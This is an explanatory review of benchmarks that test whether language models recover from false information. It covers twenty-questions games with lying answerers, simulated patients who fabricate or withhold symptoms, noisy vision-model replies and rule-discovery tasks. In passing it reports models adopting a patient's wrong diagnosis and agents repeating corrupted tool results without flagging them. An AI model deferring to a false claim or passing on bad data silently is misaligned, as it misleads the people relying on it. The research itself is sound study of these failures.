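GPT-4 lost less to the first two wrong answers together (4.1 points) than to the third alone (10.4), while Claude 2 lost more to the first two (17.1) than to the third (7.3). GPT-4's initial loss may have been small because the warning made it more careful, so it won some games it would have lost in easy mode by guessing too soon. The missing conditions would have tested this. Chance may also play a part. Chen and colleagues give neither margins of error nor the number of games each model played, but with 1,000 games per mode, a gap of 4.1 points would have a standard error of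 about 1.8.

A vague starting category lowered the strong models' accuracy more than false answers did. In another condition, Chen and colleagues gave players only the third and broadest category and answered every question truthfully. GPT-4's accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 62.5% when it had the narrowest category and four wrong answers. Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and BLOOM-176B also did worse with the broadest category, but Vicuna-7B did better, scoring 13.2% compared with 3.3% with four wrong answers. When the category was narrow, the strong models seem to have had enough spare questions to recover from wrong answers. They might have had far fewer with a broad category, but no condition combined a broad category with wrong answers.

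The category also explains why the scores are so high for Twenty Questions. People won 24% of the 145 games that Polly cites, which used a list of everyday things. Being told that the target is a musical instrument rules out most of those candidates. This also makes recovery easier, because even an ideal questioner can't guarantee success in 20 questions against four lies if it starts with more than 169 candidates.

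Many of the smallest models' losses probably had little to do with misinformation. In the printed games where the target was a guitar, LLaMA2-7B first asked how many questions there are and Falcon-7B asked what the instrument was. Both games ended there because the models had broken the yes/no rule. Vicuna-7B asked one proper question and then began questioning itself. Each of the three failed the same way in easy mode. Vicuna-33B played hard mode to the end, but its last three questions were about keyboard, vocal and reed instruments, even though it had been told truthfully at the start that the target has strings.

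Chen and colleagues capped input and output at 200 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The hard-mode instructions alone are about 120 words long. It is unclear from the published description whether the cap applied to each message or to the whole conversation. A cap on each message would have done no harm, but a cap on the whole conversation could have hurt every player, because players could not have found contradictions between earlier answers they could no longer see.

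### Counting the rounds

Chen and colleagues also report the average number of rounds, where each round is one question. A player that doesn't find the target within 20 questions is counted as taking 30 rounds. GPT-4 averaged 5.6 rounds in easy mode, 15.8 with two wrong answers, 19.5 with three and 24.5 with four.

Because of the penalty, the average rises both when a model takes longer to win and when it wins less often. A model that wins half its games in ten questions and runs out of questions in the rest averages 20 rounds, the same average as a model that wins every game on the last question.

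A wrong guess ends the game, and the rounds score for that game seems to be the number of questions asked up to then. Vicuna-7B failed in 67.8% of easy games, so its average would be above 20 if each failure counted as 30, but the reported average is 13.1. Under this scoring, a model that follows the misleading answer and guesses "violin" at question 4 gets a better rounds score than one that recovers and correctly guesses "guitar" at question 15.

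The averages still put limits on how many extra questions recovery took. If the stated rules hold, GPT-4's successful games took at most about 6.5 questions on average in easy mode and at least about 12 in hard mode. Two wrong answers and a warning therefore added five or more questions on average when it won. That is not obviously wasteful, since even an ideal questioner with 64 candidates needs at least seven extra questions to be certain of finding the answer despite two lies.

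The figures for games with four wrong answers, however, cannot all be right. If a model wins a share *a* of its games, each win takes at most 20 rounds and each loss counts for at most 30, so the average number of rounds cannot exceed 30 − 10*a*. With GPT-4's accuracy of 62.5%, the maximum is 23.75, but Chen and colleagues report 24.5. For BLOOM-176B, the maximum is 24.65 and the reported average is 27.4. The averages for five of the eleven models exceed their maximums. Either some games ran past 20 questions or the averages contain errors, so accuracy is the safer measure.

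Chen and colleagues rank models overall by averaging accuracy with a rounds score, which is 100 divided by the number of rounds. A model would have to guess correctly on the first question every time to get a rounds score of 100. The best model gets only 9.5, so accuracy largely decides the order. The two scores also appear to use different versions of hard mode. GPT-4's accuracy in the ranking is 77.5%, the mean of its easy, medium and three-wrong-answer scores, but its rounds score matches the version with two wrong answers. Using the two-wrong-answer version for both would raise its mean accuracy to 81.0%.

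### The human players

Nine unpaid volunteers provided the human comparison. Each first played one game in each of the three modes, and Chen and colleagues ranked them by the results. The best three went to hard mode, the middle three to medium and the last three to easy. The nine then split another 1,000 entities, about 111 each. The published human scores are averages of the best volunteer from each mode. Their accuracy was 74.2%, just behind Claude 2 at 75.0%, and their rounds score corresponds to about 13 questions per game.

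Taking the best of three raises the human result, but giving the easy games to the weakest players lowers it. It is also impossible to tell how much false answers hurt people's performance, because different people played each mode and the stronger players faced the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues publish only the combined figure, which is a rough reference point for the whole game, not a human standard for recovery.

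### One final guess

The prompt in every mode forbids a second guess after the final one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ending the game there stops a model from exploring other possibilities. This seriously limits BrainKing as a test of recovery, because a rejected guess is strong evidence that something went wrong earlier. A player might guess "violin", learn that this is wrong and immediately suspect the reply about the bow. BrainKing counts this as a loss, although the player has recovered in a sense that matters for a repair assistant, whose customer can report that the new part made no difference.

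A careful player can get round the rule by asking "Is it a violin?" as an ordinary question, which uses one turn. Scores therefore depend partly on whether a model distinguishes checking its favourite guess from committing to it. The hard-mode prompt makes this distinction less clear because it also includes an invitation to "propose a new guess". Final accuracy does not show which losing players were close to finding the error, but Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge from each transcript whether the player had returned to the right path.

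### Later versions of the idea

All eleven models date from 2023 or earlier, and no one appears to have published BrainKing results for newer models. The scores therefore don't show how often a current model would guess correctly.

Later guessing games address some of the weaknesses in BrainKing's answerer. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, the answerer can pass on a question that is ambiguous or only partly true, whereas BrainKing's must choose yes or no. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a version in which the answerer has a list of attributes for every possible word and must follow it even against common sense. If the list for "dog" lacks "pet", the correct reply to "Is it a type of pet?" is no. Researchers can then check every reply against the list to find the false ones.

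The test most similar to BrainKing so far, *AMIGO* (Wang and Mahjoubfar, 2026), uses pictures. It shows a model a gallery of similar dresses, usually between six and about 40, and gives it 20 yes/no questions to find the one the answerer has chosen. The model may not ask about obvious features such as colour or sleeve length, or go through the pictures one by one. Chen and colleagues relied on GPT-3.5 to name a similar entity, whereas Wang and Mahjoubfar calculate similarity from the share of labelled attributes that two dresses have in common. In a separate test, they deliberately disturb the replies. They also instruct the model to keep asking verification questions if the answers seem inconsistent, so it too has some guidance on handling conflicts.

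Wang and Mahjoubfar also count correct guesses separately when the answers had not narrowed the gallery to that dress. Blind guessing would succeed 4.2% of the time in their largest galleries and 14.5% in their smallest. BrainKing's accuracy score includes such lucky guesses. A player told that the target is a musical instrument might well guess "guitar" regardless of the answer it received about the bow.

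## Patients who keep up a false story

BrainKing's false answers pointed to one rival, but they were mixed with true ones, such as the answer about the guitar's frets. A patient who invents an illness may give no true answers that contradict the story. A man who falsely reports slurred speech can add blurred vision when the doctor asks about his eyes, and each symptom makes the other more believable. The doctor bases follow-up questions on the false story, so the replies seem to confirm it.

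Suppose a doctor thinks two illnesses equally likely and hears three answers that fit the wrong one. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being false, each multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong illness by nine, and after three they stand at 729 to 1. Now suppose that nine patients in ten tell the truth throughout, while the tenth gives these same three answers whatever the real illness is. The first answer puts the odds at 10 to 1, and the next two add nothing, because any patient who gave the first would also give the others, whichever illness they had. A doctor who treats the answers as independent is therefore far too confident and needs more evidence to correct the mistake. One true answer on a point outside the story, with the usual 10% chance of error, would bring odds of 10 to 1 down to roughly even, but would bring odds of 729 to 1 down only to 81 to 1.

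### The scripted patients

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, April 2026) measures how much different kinds of difficult patient lower a model's accuracy. It starts from 107 cases that Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues (2024) compiled for *AgentClinic*, an earlier test with simulated consultations. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to reduce each case to between 8 and 16 facts that a patient could report, such as when a symptom began, leaving out examination and laboratory findings. They kept the 85 cases that at least one of their five doctor models diagnosed correctly when the patient cooperated. If they used those same consultations as the clean run, a few lucky diagnoses raised the clean score, and the losses below are slightly too large.

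Claude Opus 4.5 played all the patients. It gave only the main complaint at first and let the difficult behaviour emerge gradually. Patients could be uncooperative in five ways, each with a moderate and an extreme level. A language model wrote a separate script for each case and behaviour, and Luo and colleagues checked the scripts by hand. There were 17 patient configurations: one cooperative, ten with a single difficult behaviour and six with two at once. Each of the five doctors saw all 85 cases in every configuration, for a total of 7,225 consultations of at most 20 turns each.

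| Aspect of behaviour | Moderate level | Mean change in accuracy (points) | Extreme level | Mean change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Occasional contradiction | −3.1 | Fabricating | −22.4 |
| Understanding of the illness | Partial understanding | −5.9 | Complete denial | −10.3 |
| Disclosure | Reluctant | −2.8 | Withholding | −9.9 |
| Attitude | Impatient | −6.6 | Dominant | −8.2 |
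| Expression | Vague | +0.7 | Incoherent | +2.4 |

Incoherent patients did no harm, probably because they talked so much. Doctors heard slightly more of the relevant facts from them than from cooperative patients, and in fewer turns.

### Fabricating and withholding

Fabrication was the only behaviour that lowered accuracy significantly for all five models. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses.

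| Doctor model | Cooperative | Occasional contradiction | Withholding | Fabricating | Average turns (cooperative patient) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 85.9 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 12.3 |

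Gemini fell from 77 correct diagnoses to 51 and lost its lead to GPT-5.4. It had the largest loss even though it was the only model run with written reasoning switched on. Small differences in the table mean little, because chance alone can probably move a score by several points. One case is worth 1.2 points, and Claude scored 7.1 points higher with vague patients than with cooperative ones. The average loss of 3.1 points to occasional contradictions could be noise, but the loss of 22.4 points to fabrication is too large and too consistent to be explained that way.

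A patient who fabricates consistently gives the doctor only one version of events, so there is no contradiction to prompt further questions. A patient can also mislead by withholding information. In one case of haemophilia, the patient said nothing false but hid his bruising, swollen joints and family history. The doctors diagnosed ordinary bleeding after a tooth extraction, which was sensible given what they had heard.

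Luo and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of a case's key facts that came out in the conversation, to separate the effect of missing facts from that of false ones. Coverage fell by about 6 percentage points with fabricating patients and about 8 with withholding ones. The doctors missed a similar number of true facts in both conditions, but their accuracy fell more than twice as much with fabricating patients, so the false facts must account for much of the difference.

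The two losses do not compare equal amounts of fabrication and withholding, however. Luo and colleagues report neither how many false statements the fabricating patients made nor how many facts the withholding patients concealed to the end. They also designed the withheld facts to be recoverable. In one script, the patient hides nine of 15 facts but reveals them if the doctor asks directly, explains why the question matters and offers reassurance. A patient who never revealed them would have caused a larger loss.

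### Two behaviours at once

Real patients can both hide things and make things up. To judge whether two behaviours are worse together than their separate effects suggest, Luo and colleagues compute an *observed-to-expected ratio*. If A₀ is accuracy with a cooperative patient, A₁ and A₂ are the accuracies with each behaviour alone, and A₁₂ is the accuracy with both, then

O/E = A₁₂ · A₀ / (A₁ · A₂).

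Claude's clean accuracy was 77.6%. It kept 71% of that accuracy (55.3/77.6) with fabricating patients and 88% (68.2/77.6) with withholding ones. If the two effects are independent, the combination should leave 71% of 88% of 77.6%, which is 48.6%. Claude scored 29.4%, so its ratio of actual to expected accuracy is 0.61. A ratio of 1 means that the behaviours do not make each other worse.

| Combination | Mean accuracy (%) | Mean O/E |
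|---|---|---|
| Fabricating and withholding | 40.2 | 0.81 |
| Fabricating and incoherent | 40.9 | 0.70 |
| Fabricating and denial | 37.4 | 0.78 |
| Withholding and dominant | 67.3 | 1.09 |
| Withholding and incoherent | 69.2 | 0.97 |
| Withholding and denial | 60.0 | 0.99 |

Only the combinations with fabrication have ratios clearly below 1. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the invented story filling gaps that other behaviours leave. That explanation fits withholding, but it doesn't fit the lowest ratio in the table, which is for fabrication combined with incoherence, because incoherent patients leave no gaps. Muddled speech may make inconsistencies in a false story harder to notice, but nobody has tested this.

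Results for individual models also differed widely from the averages. Gemini's ratio for fabricating and withholding works out at 1.04, so the two behaviours together were no worse than expected. For fabricating and denial, its ratio was 0.66 and its accuracy fell from 90.6% to 36.5%, the biggest loss in the study.

### Two questions that got past the story

One patient is a 59-year-old man with benign paroxysmal positional vertigo, an inner-ear disorder in which moving the head sets off a short spell of spinning. His attack began at bedtime, lasted about three minutes and fully passed. When he fabricates, he says that it lasted 10 to 15 minutes, that he did not vomit and that he still feels a little off, but he corrects each statement later in the conversation. When he withholds, he doesn't mention the head movement or the short duration until the doctor presses him. All five models diagnosed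 him correctly both when he fabricated and when he withheld.

When he did both, four of the five diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a temporary interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. The false duration now stood uncorrected, and the facts that pointed to the inner ear stayed hidden. (How elaborate the false story was is unclear. Luo and colleagues mention slurred speech and blurred vision when they discuss the case, but the script they print contains only the three corrected statements.)

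The exception was Qwen, the weakest of the five models when patients cooperated. It asked whether the attack had started right after a change of head position, "such as rolling over in bed", and the patient said yes. Qwen then carried out a physical test that brought the vertigo back. *MedDialBench* supplies no examination results, so the patient model presumably made up the result, but Qwen's question had already exposed the cause.

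Another patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion. This patient combined denial with fabrication, inventing a pounding headache, neck pain when he looked down, and diarrhoea. A headache and a stiff neck with fever suggest meningitis, and four models diagnosed it. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medication. Claude asked, learned that the patient took the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the right diagnosis.

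Both questions distinguished the true illness from the false one, as the question about stripes would have done in the tiger game, and the patient's false story did not cover either topic. If the patient had also lied about his medicines, Claude's question would not have worked, and only a prescription record or a blood test could then have corrected the doctor's mistake.

### Do more questions help?

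Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can make up for missing information but not for false information, which calls for outside checks such as laboratory results and health records. They base this mainly on a comparison between models that ask many questions and models that ask few. When patients were both withholding and dominant, coverage fell by 12 to 14 points for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which ask many, and by 16 to 18 points for Claude and Gemini, which ask few. When patients gave false information, a judge model attributed between 22% and 32% of diagnoses to the falsehoods regardless of the number of turns, though a second judge often disagreed about which ones.

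Their accuracy figures do not show the same pattern. Withholding lowered accuracy by an average of 10.0 points for the two models that ask many questions and 11.8 points for the two that ask few. Fabrication lowered it by 19.4 and 26.5 points. The models that asked more had a larger advantage under fabrication than under withholding, the opposite of what the conclusion predicts. Qwen, which asks an intermediate number of questions, lost the least accuracy under withholding. With only five models, which differ in many other ways, these results cannot show whether extra questions help against a false story.

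A better test would vary the number of questions for the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues did this, but with patients who had not been told to mislead. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 25% with 10 interactions to 52% with 20, then fell slightly with 30. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of 15 models on 1,387 cases from medical examinations, also found that accuracy levelled off in longer consultations, even though the questions became more relevant. Extra turns therefore add little accuracy beyond a certain point, even when there is no false story to overcome.

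The content of the questions matters more. *DynamicDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave the newer model GPT-5.6-luna videos of neurological patients and varied which ten medical tests it ordered, with everything else held fixed. The model diagnosed 43.7% of cases correctly when it chose the tests itself, 42.3% with a standard checklist and 25.4% with tests drawn at random. The checklist did about as well as the model's own choice, which is encouraging for a doctor who faces a false story, because the patient's answers cannot change a list drawn up in advance. A routine question about medicines would have helped the four models that diagnosed meningitis, if the patient had answered it truthfully.

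Outside checks also have limits. In a separate stress test, Li, Guo and colleagues flipped the patient's answers about medical history. At 80% corruption, accuracy fell for every model, and ordering more tests did not make up for the loss. The models could not ask the patient anything further, so the experiment does not show whether a follow-up question would have exposed the errors.

The advice to improve questioning when facts are missing and add outside checks when they are false also assumes that the doctor knows which problem it has. It may not, because a patient with a false story looks cooperative. The cases in *MedDialBench* suggest that an easier first step is to ask a question that would separate the leading diagnosis from its closest rivals, even when every answer so far agrees.

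### Checking the simulated patient

These results depend on the language model playing the patient to lie when instructed to. If it tells the truth, the doctor gets an easier case and looks more robust than it is. If the patient fabricates in a share s of consultations and answers truthfully in the rest, the measured loss of accuracy is s times the real loss. A real loss of 23.7 points would be measured as 22.4 points if the patient fabricated in 94.3% of consultations, but as 7.1 points if it fabricated in 30%.

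Low rates like this do occur. Luo and colleagues tried four models as patients in a pilot case whose script required nine behaviours, such as concealing night sweats at first and contradicting the timeline. Claude Opus 4.5 did all nine, Qwen3-Max six, Gemini 3 Pro five and GPT-5.1 two. GPT-5.1 came across as a slightly reserved but helpful patient. Smaller models had particular trouble portraying fabrication and incoherence. The best two scored between 0.15 and 0.35 out of 1 on these behaviours, compared with about 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

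For the full study, Qwen3-Max checked 100 consultations. In 66 of the 70 with a difficult patient (94.3%), the patient showed every scripted behaviour, and no patient added an unscripted one. The overall rate is reassuring, but the check provides less evidence about fabrication in particular, because only 44 of the 100 consultations had a single difficult behaviour, or about four for each of the ten behaviours.

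*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a related test that simulates visits to a general practitioner, gave a somewhat lower figure. Two senior physicians read 32 consultations and judged that the patient had kept to the assigned character in 87.5% of them. Those characters included disoriented patients and patients with poor recall, not deliberate liars, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

A simulated patient can follow its script and still be unrealistic. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares 17 models with students who took part in a study of feigned injury. The researchers in that study told some uninjured students to pretend to be injured, with a tuition discount as the reward. These students did not report more severe symptoms overall than the genuinely injured ones. When the models switched from playing an injured student to playing a pretender, 15 of the 17 raised their total score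 on the questionnaire and gave more answers at the "extremely" end of the scale. Claude Opus 4.5 was one of the two exceptions. The models may behave differently in conversation, but these results suggest that simulated liars may exaggerate their symptoms, and doctors trained or tested on them might not be ready for a patient who feigns moderate ones.

In the earlier *AgentClinic*, the patient model followed its instructions less reliably. Schmidgall and colleagues defined 24 biases that a prompt could give to the patient or the doctor. A biased patient might be convinced by internet research that he had cancer, or might distrust the doctor. With GPT-4 in both roles, cognitive biases in the patient lowered accuracy from 52% to 48%, a drop about the size of the margin of error. But GPT-4 openly refused the instruction 25 times in 215 dialogues with gender bias. Replacing GPT-4 with another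 model as the patient, without any bias, also lowered accuracy to 48% or 46%. The small effect of the biases is therefore weak evidence that the doctor could resist them.

Most of these biases also concern what patients think rather than what they report. In one printed example, the patient mistakenly suspects cancer but accurately tells the doctor that he has had no fever, weight loss or night sweats.

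### Contradictions and false beliefs

*Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded conversations instead of simulated patients. Its test, CPB-Bench, contains 692 real or role-played consultations in English and Chinese. In each, the patient does at least one of four things: contradicts himself, states a medical falsehood, proposes his own diagnosis or resists care. The researchers cut the conversation off at that point and judged the model's next reply.

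Models had the most trouble with contradictions. When a doctor asked about new foods, for example, a parent mentioned millet porridge and then said the child had had no new foods. Models often accepted one of two such statements and carried on without asking which was true. In a separate test with 50 dangerous or impossible measurements, GPT-4 failed to question 31 and Llama-3.3-70B failed to question 35, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only two. Contradictions and implausible values should be easier to catch than a consistent false story, because the answer itself contains the evidence against them.

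Li, Jie and colleagues took 189 cases in which a model had failed and let it continue the conversation with a simulated patient, but the models rarely corrected themselves. When the prompt named the mistakes to avoid, GPT-4's failures fell from 30 to one, but it made unnecessary corrections in 45 of 352 ordinary conversations, compared with three before. (GPT-4o did this counting, with an accuracy of about 78%.) A doctor model that doubts every answer would probably handle patients who lie better, but do worse with other patients.

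No one appears to have published *MedDialBench* results for the models of autumn 2026, but an October experiment tested two of them and isolated the effect of a false belief. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), patients described their symptoms truthfully and then insisted for three turns on a wrong diagnosis, without adding new symptoms. Across nine models and several kinds of wrong belief, the doctor adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the belief was a plausible alternative to the right answer, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the disease was made up, the figures were 0% and 2.8%.

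The newer models thus resist a false opinion fairly well when they have the true symptoms. But a fabricating patient reports false symptoms, so a doctor who sets aside the patient's opinion and reasons carefully from the reported symptoms will still reach the wrong diagnosis.

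## Whether models notice that an answer is wrong

To notice that it has accepted a false answer, a model has to keep track of the answers it has received, ask a question that overlaps with them, see that the new answer conflicts with an old one, and decide which of the two to doubt. A failure at any of these steps usually leads to the same confident wrong answer, so researchers have to read the model's questions and reasoning to find out which step failed.

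### What noticing takes

A model may not use earlier answers even when they are in the conversation. Qwen3-8B, for example, rarely named the city in the games of Pedrozo and colleagues, although the answers nearly identified it. A model that fails to combine true answers will probably also miss a contradiction between a true answer and a false one.

An efficient questioner avoids overlapping questions, which are questions whose answers it should already know. *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) uses such questions with the roles reversed, so that a script asks and the model under test answers. If every word that still fits the model's answers is a kind of mammal, the script may ask whether the secret word is a mammal, and a "no" would contradict the earlier answers.

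Agents often repeat a corrupted answer without questioning or checking it. Tao and Yin counted the runs in which an agent gave the corrupted answer without mentioning a problem or gathering new evidence. In the LangGraph agent framework, GPT-5.4-mini did this in 79% of the runs in which a tool gave it a corrupted number, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 26%. When the tool had changed a label or the meaning of a column, the rates were 21% and 0%. The rates also varied by framework. In smolagents, GPT-5.4-mini's were 52% for numbers and 60% for labels and column meanings.

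Conflicts are also harder for models to notice when there is no error message. Kraishan found that agents react mainly to explicit errors, and more reasoning did not change this. Three reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than non-reasoning models from the same families, although they changed their next action 10.4 points more often. A judge model read what the agent said after each result, so it may have missed doubts that appeared only in a reasoning model's private reasoning. For one of the three pairs, Kraishan also added an instruction to check every result, but this did not change how often the agents noticed problems.

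A questioner can notice that two answers conflict without knowing which is false. Suppose that in the animal game the questioner is told that the animal has a spotted coat and then that it has stripes, but no candidate has both. If the two answers are equally reliable, the tiger, the leopard and the jaguar are now equally likely, and the questioner needs another question to tell the tiger from the other two, such as whether the animal is the largest cat.

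Models can struggle to revise a conclusion even when they are told about the change. *DeltaLogic* (2026) takes a logic problem, edits one premise and asks for the conclusion again. Small models that did well on the original problems still failed on the edited ones. Some kept a conclusion that no longer followed, while others dropped one that the edit had not affected or declined to answer.

### Questioning an unreliable vision model

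*How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced VisualNoiseQA, a test that involves all of these steps. A text-only model answers a multiple-choice question about an image it cannot see. It can send questions to a vision model, whose answers are unreliable. The vision model answers each question five times, and the questioner receives one of the replies, drawn at random, with a consistency score, which is the number of replies out of five that have the same meaning as that one. The vision model has no memory of earlier questions, so unlike a lying patient, it cannot make its later answers fit its earlier ones.

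Nguyen and colleagues chose items that the vision model got wrong more often than right. They asked the model each candidate question 11 times and kept the question if between one and five replies were correct. People who couldn't see the image then questioned the same model in writing, and the researchers kept only items that a person had solved. Using two vision models and five collections of questions, they produced 1,000 items about everyday scenes, charts and subjects that need background knowledge, such as the name of a landmark.

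In one example, the question is where a woman is standing in relation to a man. The vision model replies that she is behind him, with a score of 3/5. A weak questioner asks for confirmation, gets the same reply with a score of 4/5, and answers "behind". A stronger questioner asks about something else and learns that the two are walking arm in arm. People usually walk arm in arm side by side, so she is probably beside him, which is correct.

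The false reply could score 4/5 because the score measures how often the vision model gives the same answer, and something in the image may cause the same error nearly every time. As with the hat in the card game, asking about a related fact was more useful than repeating the question. Even then, the questioner can detect the conflict between "behind him" and "arm in arm" only if it has learned that people walking arm in arm are side by side.

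### Accuracy compared with people

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the sensor was Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the models followed the instructions Nguyen and colleagues wrote for the task.

| Questioner | Everyday scenes | Charts | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.0 | 92.0 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 50.8 | 60.6 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 42.0 | 29.0 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 49.4 | 45.0 | 48.1 |
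| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.8 | 29.2 | 35.7 |
| None (vision model asked directly) | 20.3 | 33.7 | 25.3 |

The best result for any model, in any of the three categories and with either sensor, was 67.7%. People scored between 69.3% and 92.0%.

The chart questions are yes/no, so guessing would score 50%. Because of the selection rule, the vision model's majority reply to the original question is always wrong, so a questioner that relies on it will do worse than chance, as GPT-5 Mini and Qwen2.5-7B did. Reversing all of the vision model's direct replies would have scored about 66%, more than any of the models. Neither the models nor the people could have predicted that this would work, but the people still scored 92%.

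Some of the human advantage comes from the way the items were chosen. Nguyen and colleagues dropped every question that their annotators could not solve, but applied no similar filter for models. The human scores came from different people, but on items that humans were already known to be able to solve. These people could also look up unfamiliar terms on knowledge questions. These advantages are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points on charts, where nobody could look anything up.

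VisualNoiseQA has no run with truthful replies, so it's unclear how many items the models would have failed anyway. In a small pilot, Nguyen and colleagues used a better vision model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, on items selected for InternVL3.5-8B, one of their two original sensors. Adding Qwen3.5-122B as a questioner raised accuracy on charts from 37.8% with Gemini alone to 68.6%, but lowered it on one set of knowledge questions from 85.2% to 81.0%.

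### Three ways of questioning

Nguyen and colleagues compared three strategies. In ReAct, the model writes down a thought and then either asks a question or answers. In Uncertainty of Thoughts, it drafts several questions, predicts the likely replies to each, and asks the one it expects to be most informative. In belief-state prompting, their own strategy, they instruct the model to start with equal probabilities for all options, update them after each reply, cross-check replies with low scores, and answer once it is at least 90% sure.

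Uncertainty of Thoughts was usually the least accurate, even though it led some models to ask the most questions (GPT-5 Mini averaged up to 9.8). On charts, Qwen3.5-122B scored 35.4% with it and 60.6% with belief-state prompting. This pattern fits the theory of searching with errors, but the strategies differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

Belief-state prompting helped the strongest model, but mainly on charts, where that model had scored 45.0% with ReAct. It often made weaker models worse. On the same charts, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58.2% with ReAct to 40.8% with belief-state prompting. Nguyen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on 1,800 of its own successful conversations, after which it improved on some collections and got worse on others.

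They also measured whether models were consistent only when they were right. Each model except GPT-5 Mini answered every item five times, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. The expected calibration error sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. On everyday scenes, the error was 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone and 0.22 when Qwen3.5-122B questioned it. On charts, GPT-oss-20B had an error of 0.53 and an accuracy of 35.2%, so its runs tended to agree on the same wrong answers. A low error is not proof of good reasoning, though, because a model whose answers vary from run to run also has low confidence by this measure.

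Nguyen and colleagues tested the value of the consistency score by removing it or replacing it with a random number. They tested only two models this way, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The true score helped on most of the scene and chart questions, but it sometimes hurt on one set of knowledge questions because the vision model could give consistent but wrong answers. People's accuracy fell sharply when the score was random, which suggests that they relied on it more than the models did.

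### What people asked that models did not

The models could have asked more questions, since no conversation reached the limit of 100 rounds. With belief-state prompting, they averaged 3.6 to 5.3 questions, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for people.

Nguyen and colleagues used a judge model to sort 1,937 questions by type. People opened with a broad request, such as "Describe the image", in 97% of conversations. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 75% and Qwen2.5-7B in 38%. In later rounds, Qwen2.5-7B asked the vision model to confirm a claim in 23% of its questions, compared with 15% for Qwen3.5-122B and 13% for people.

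The stronger model sought confirmation about as often as people did, although the researchers emphasise this habit. A larger difference is that people kept asking for descriptions. After the first round, 26% of their questions were still broad, compared with 8% for Qwen3.5-122B and 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. A broad question can bring up a detail that nobody thought to ask about, like the linked arms. Direct challenges to an earlier reply, such as "You said red—could it be orange?", seem to have mattered less. Together with one other type of question, they made up only about 5% of people's later questions, a smaller share than for either model.

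Qwen2.5-7B also became confident early. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 2,000 conversations and had the two models estimate the probability they had given each option at each step. On everyday scenes, Qwen2.5-7B put one option above 70% after a single reply in 46% of conversations, compared with 13% for Qwen3.5-122B. Its final confidence was higher when it was wrong (93%) than when it was right (89%). The models reconstructed these estimates afterwards, so the figures may not match whatever guided the original choices.

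### Seeing the contradiction and still choosing wrongly

Another item asks how a woman's boots and jeans are positioned, and the right answer is that they are next to each other. A human questioner heard that the jeans were over the boots (4/5) and then that the boots were over the jeans (5/5). The person then asked what was near each, and concluded from the descriptions that neither covered the other.

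Both models received similarly contradictory replies. Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the contradiction in its reasoning, then accepted the higher-scoring reply. Qwen3.5-122B also noticed it and asked two more questions, but followed the later, higher-scoring replies to the opposite wrong answer. Both models had remembered the replies, asked overlapping questions and noticed the conflict, but they failed to decide which replies to doubt. Contradictory replies can both be false, and neither model seems to have acted on that possibility.

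### Tests that could prove the questioner wrong

Psychologists have long studied people's habit of looking for evidence that agrees with their ideas. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, then told them whether other triples they proposed also fitted. A typical participant suspects "even numbers going up by two", tries 8-10-12, and is told yes. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so tests like this always get a yes and can't show that the idea is wrong. Trying 1-2-3 would show it, because the answer is yes even though the numbers don't go up by two. Only six of the 29 participants got the rule right at their first attempt.

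In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 11 models, counting versions with and without written reasoning as separate models. Each of the 80 games began with a triple that fitted four different rules, one of which was the target. For 45 rounds, the model alternated between stating its current guess and proposing a triple. The researchers turned each guess into a short program to check whether the next triple fitted it, and counted a triple that did not fit as a test against the guess.

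Every model tested in favour of its guess more often than against it. The table shows the six models that reasoned in writing, with the results of two prompts that psychologists had first tried on people. Think-in-Opposites is an instruction to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. Dual-Goal is an instruction to find two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all the others, called MED. A triple outside the first rule then counts as an example of the second instead of a failure.

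| Model | Tests against its own guess, ordinary prompt (%) | Games solved, ordinary prompt (%) | Games solved, Think-in-Opposites (%) | Games solved, Dual-Goal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 73 | 78 | 78 |
| QwQ-32B | 27 | 50 | 59 | 58 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12 | 41 | 61 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-70B | 24 | 35 | 46 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B | 16 | 34 | 48 | 58 |
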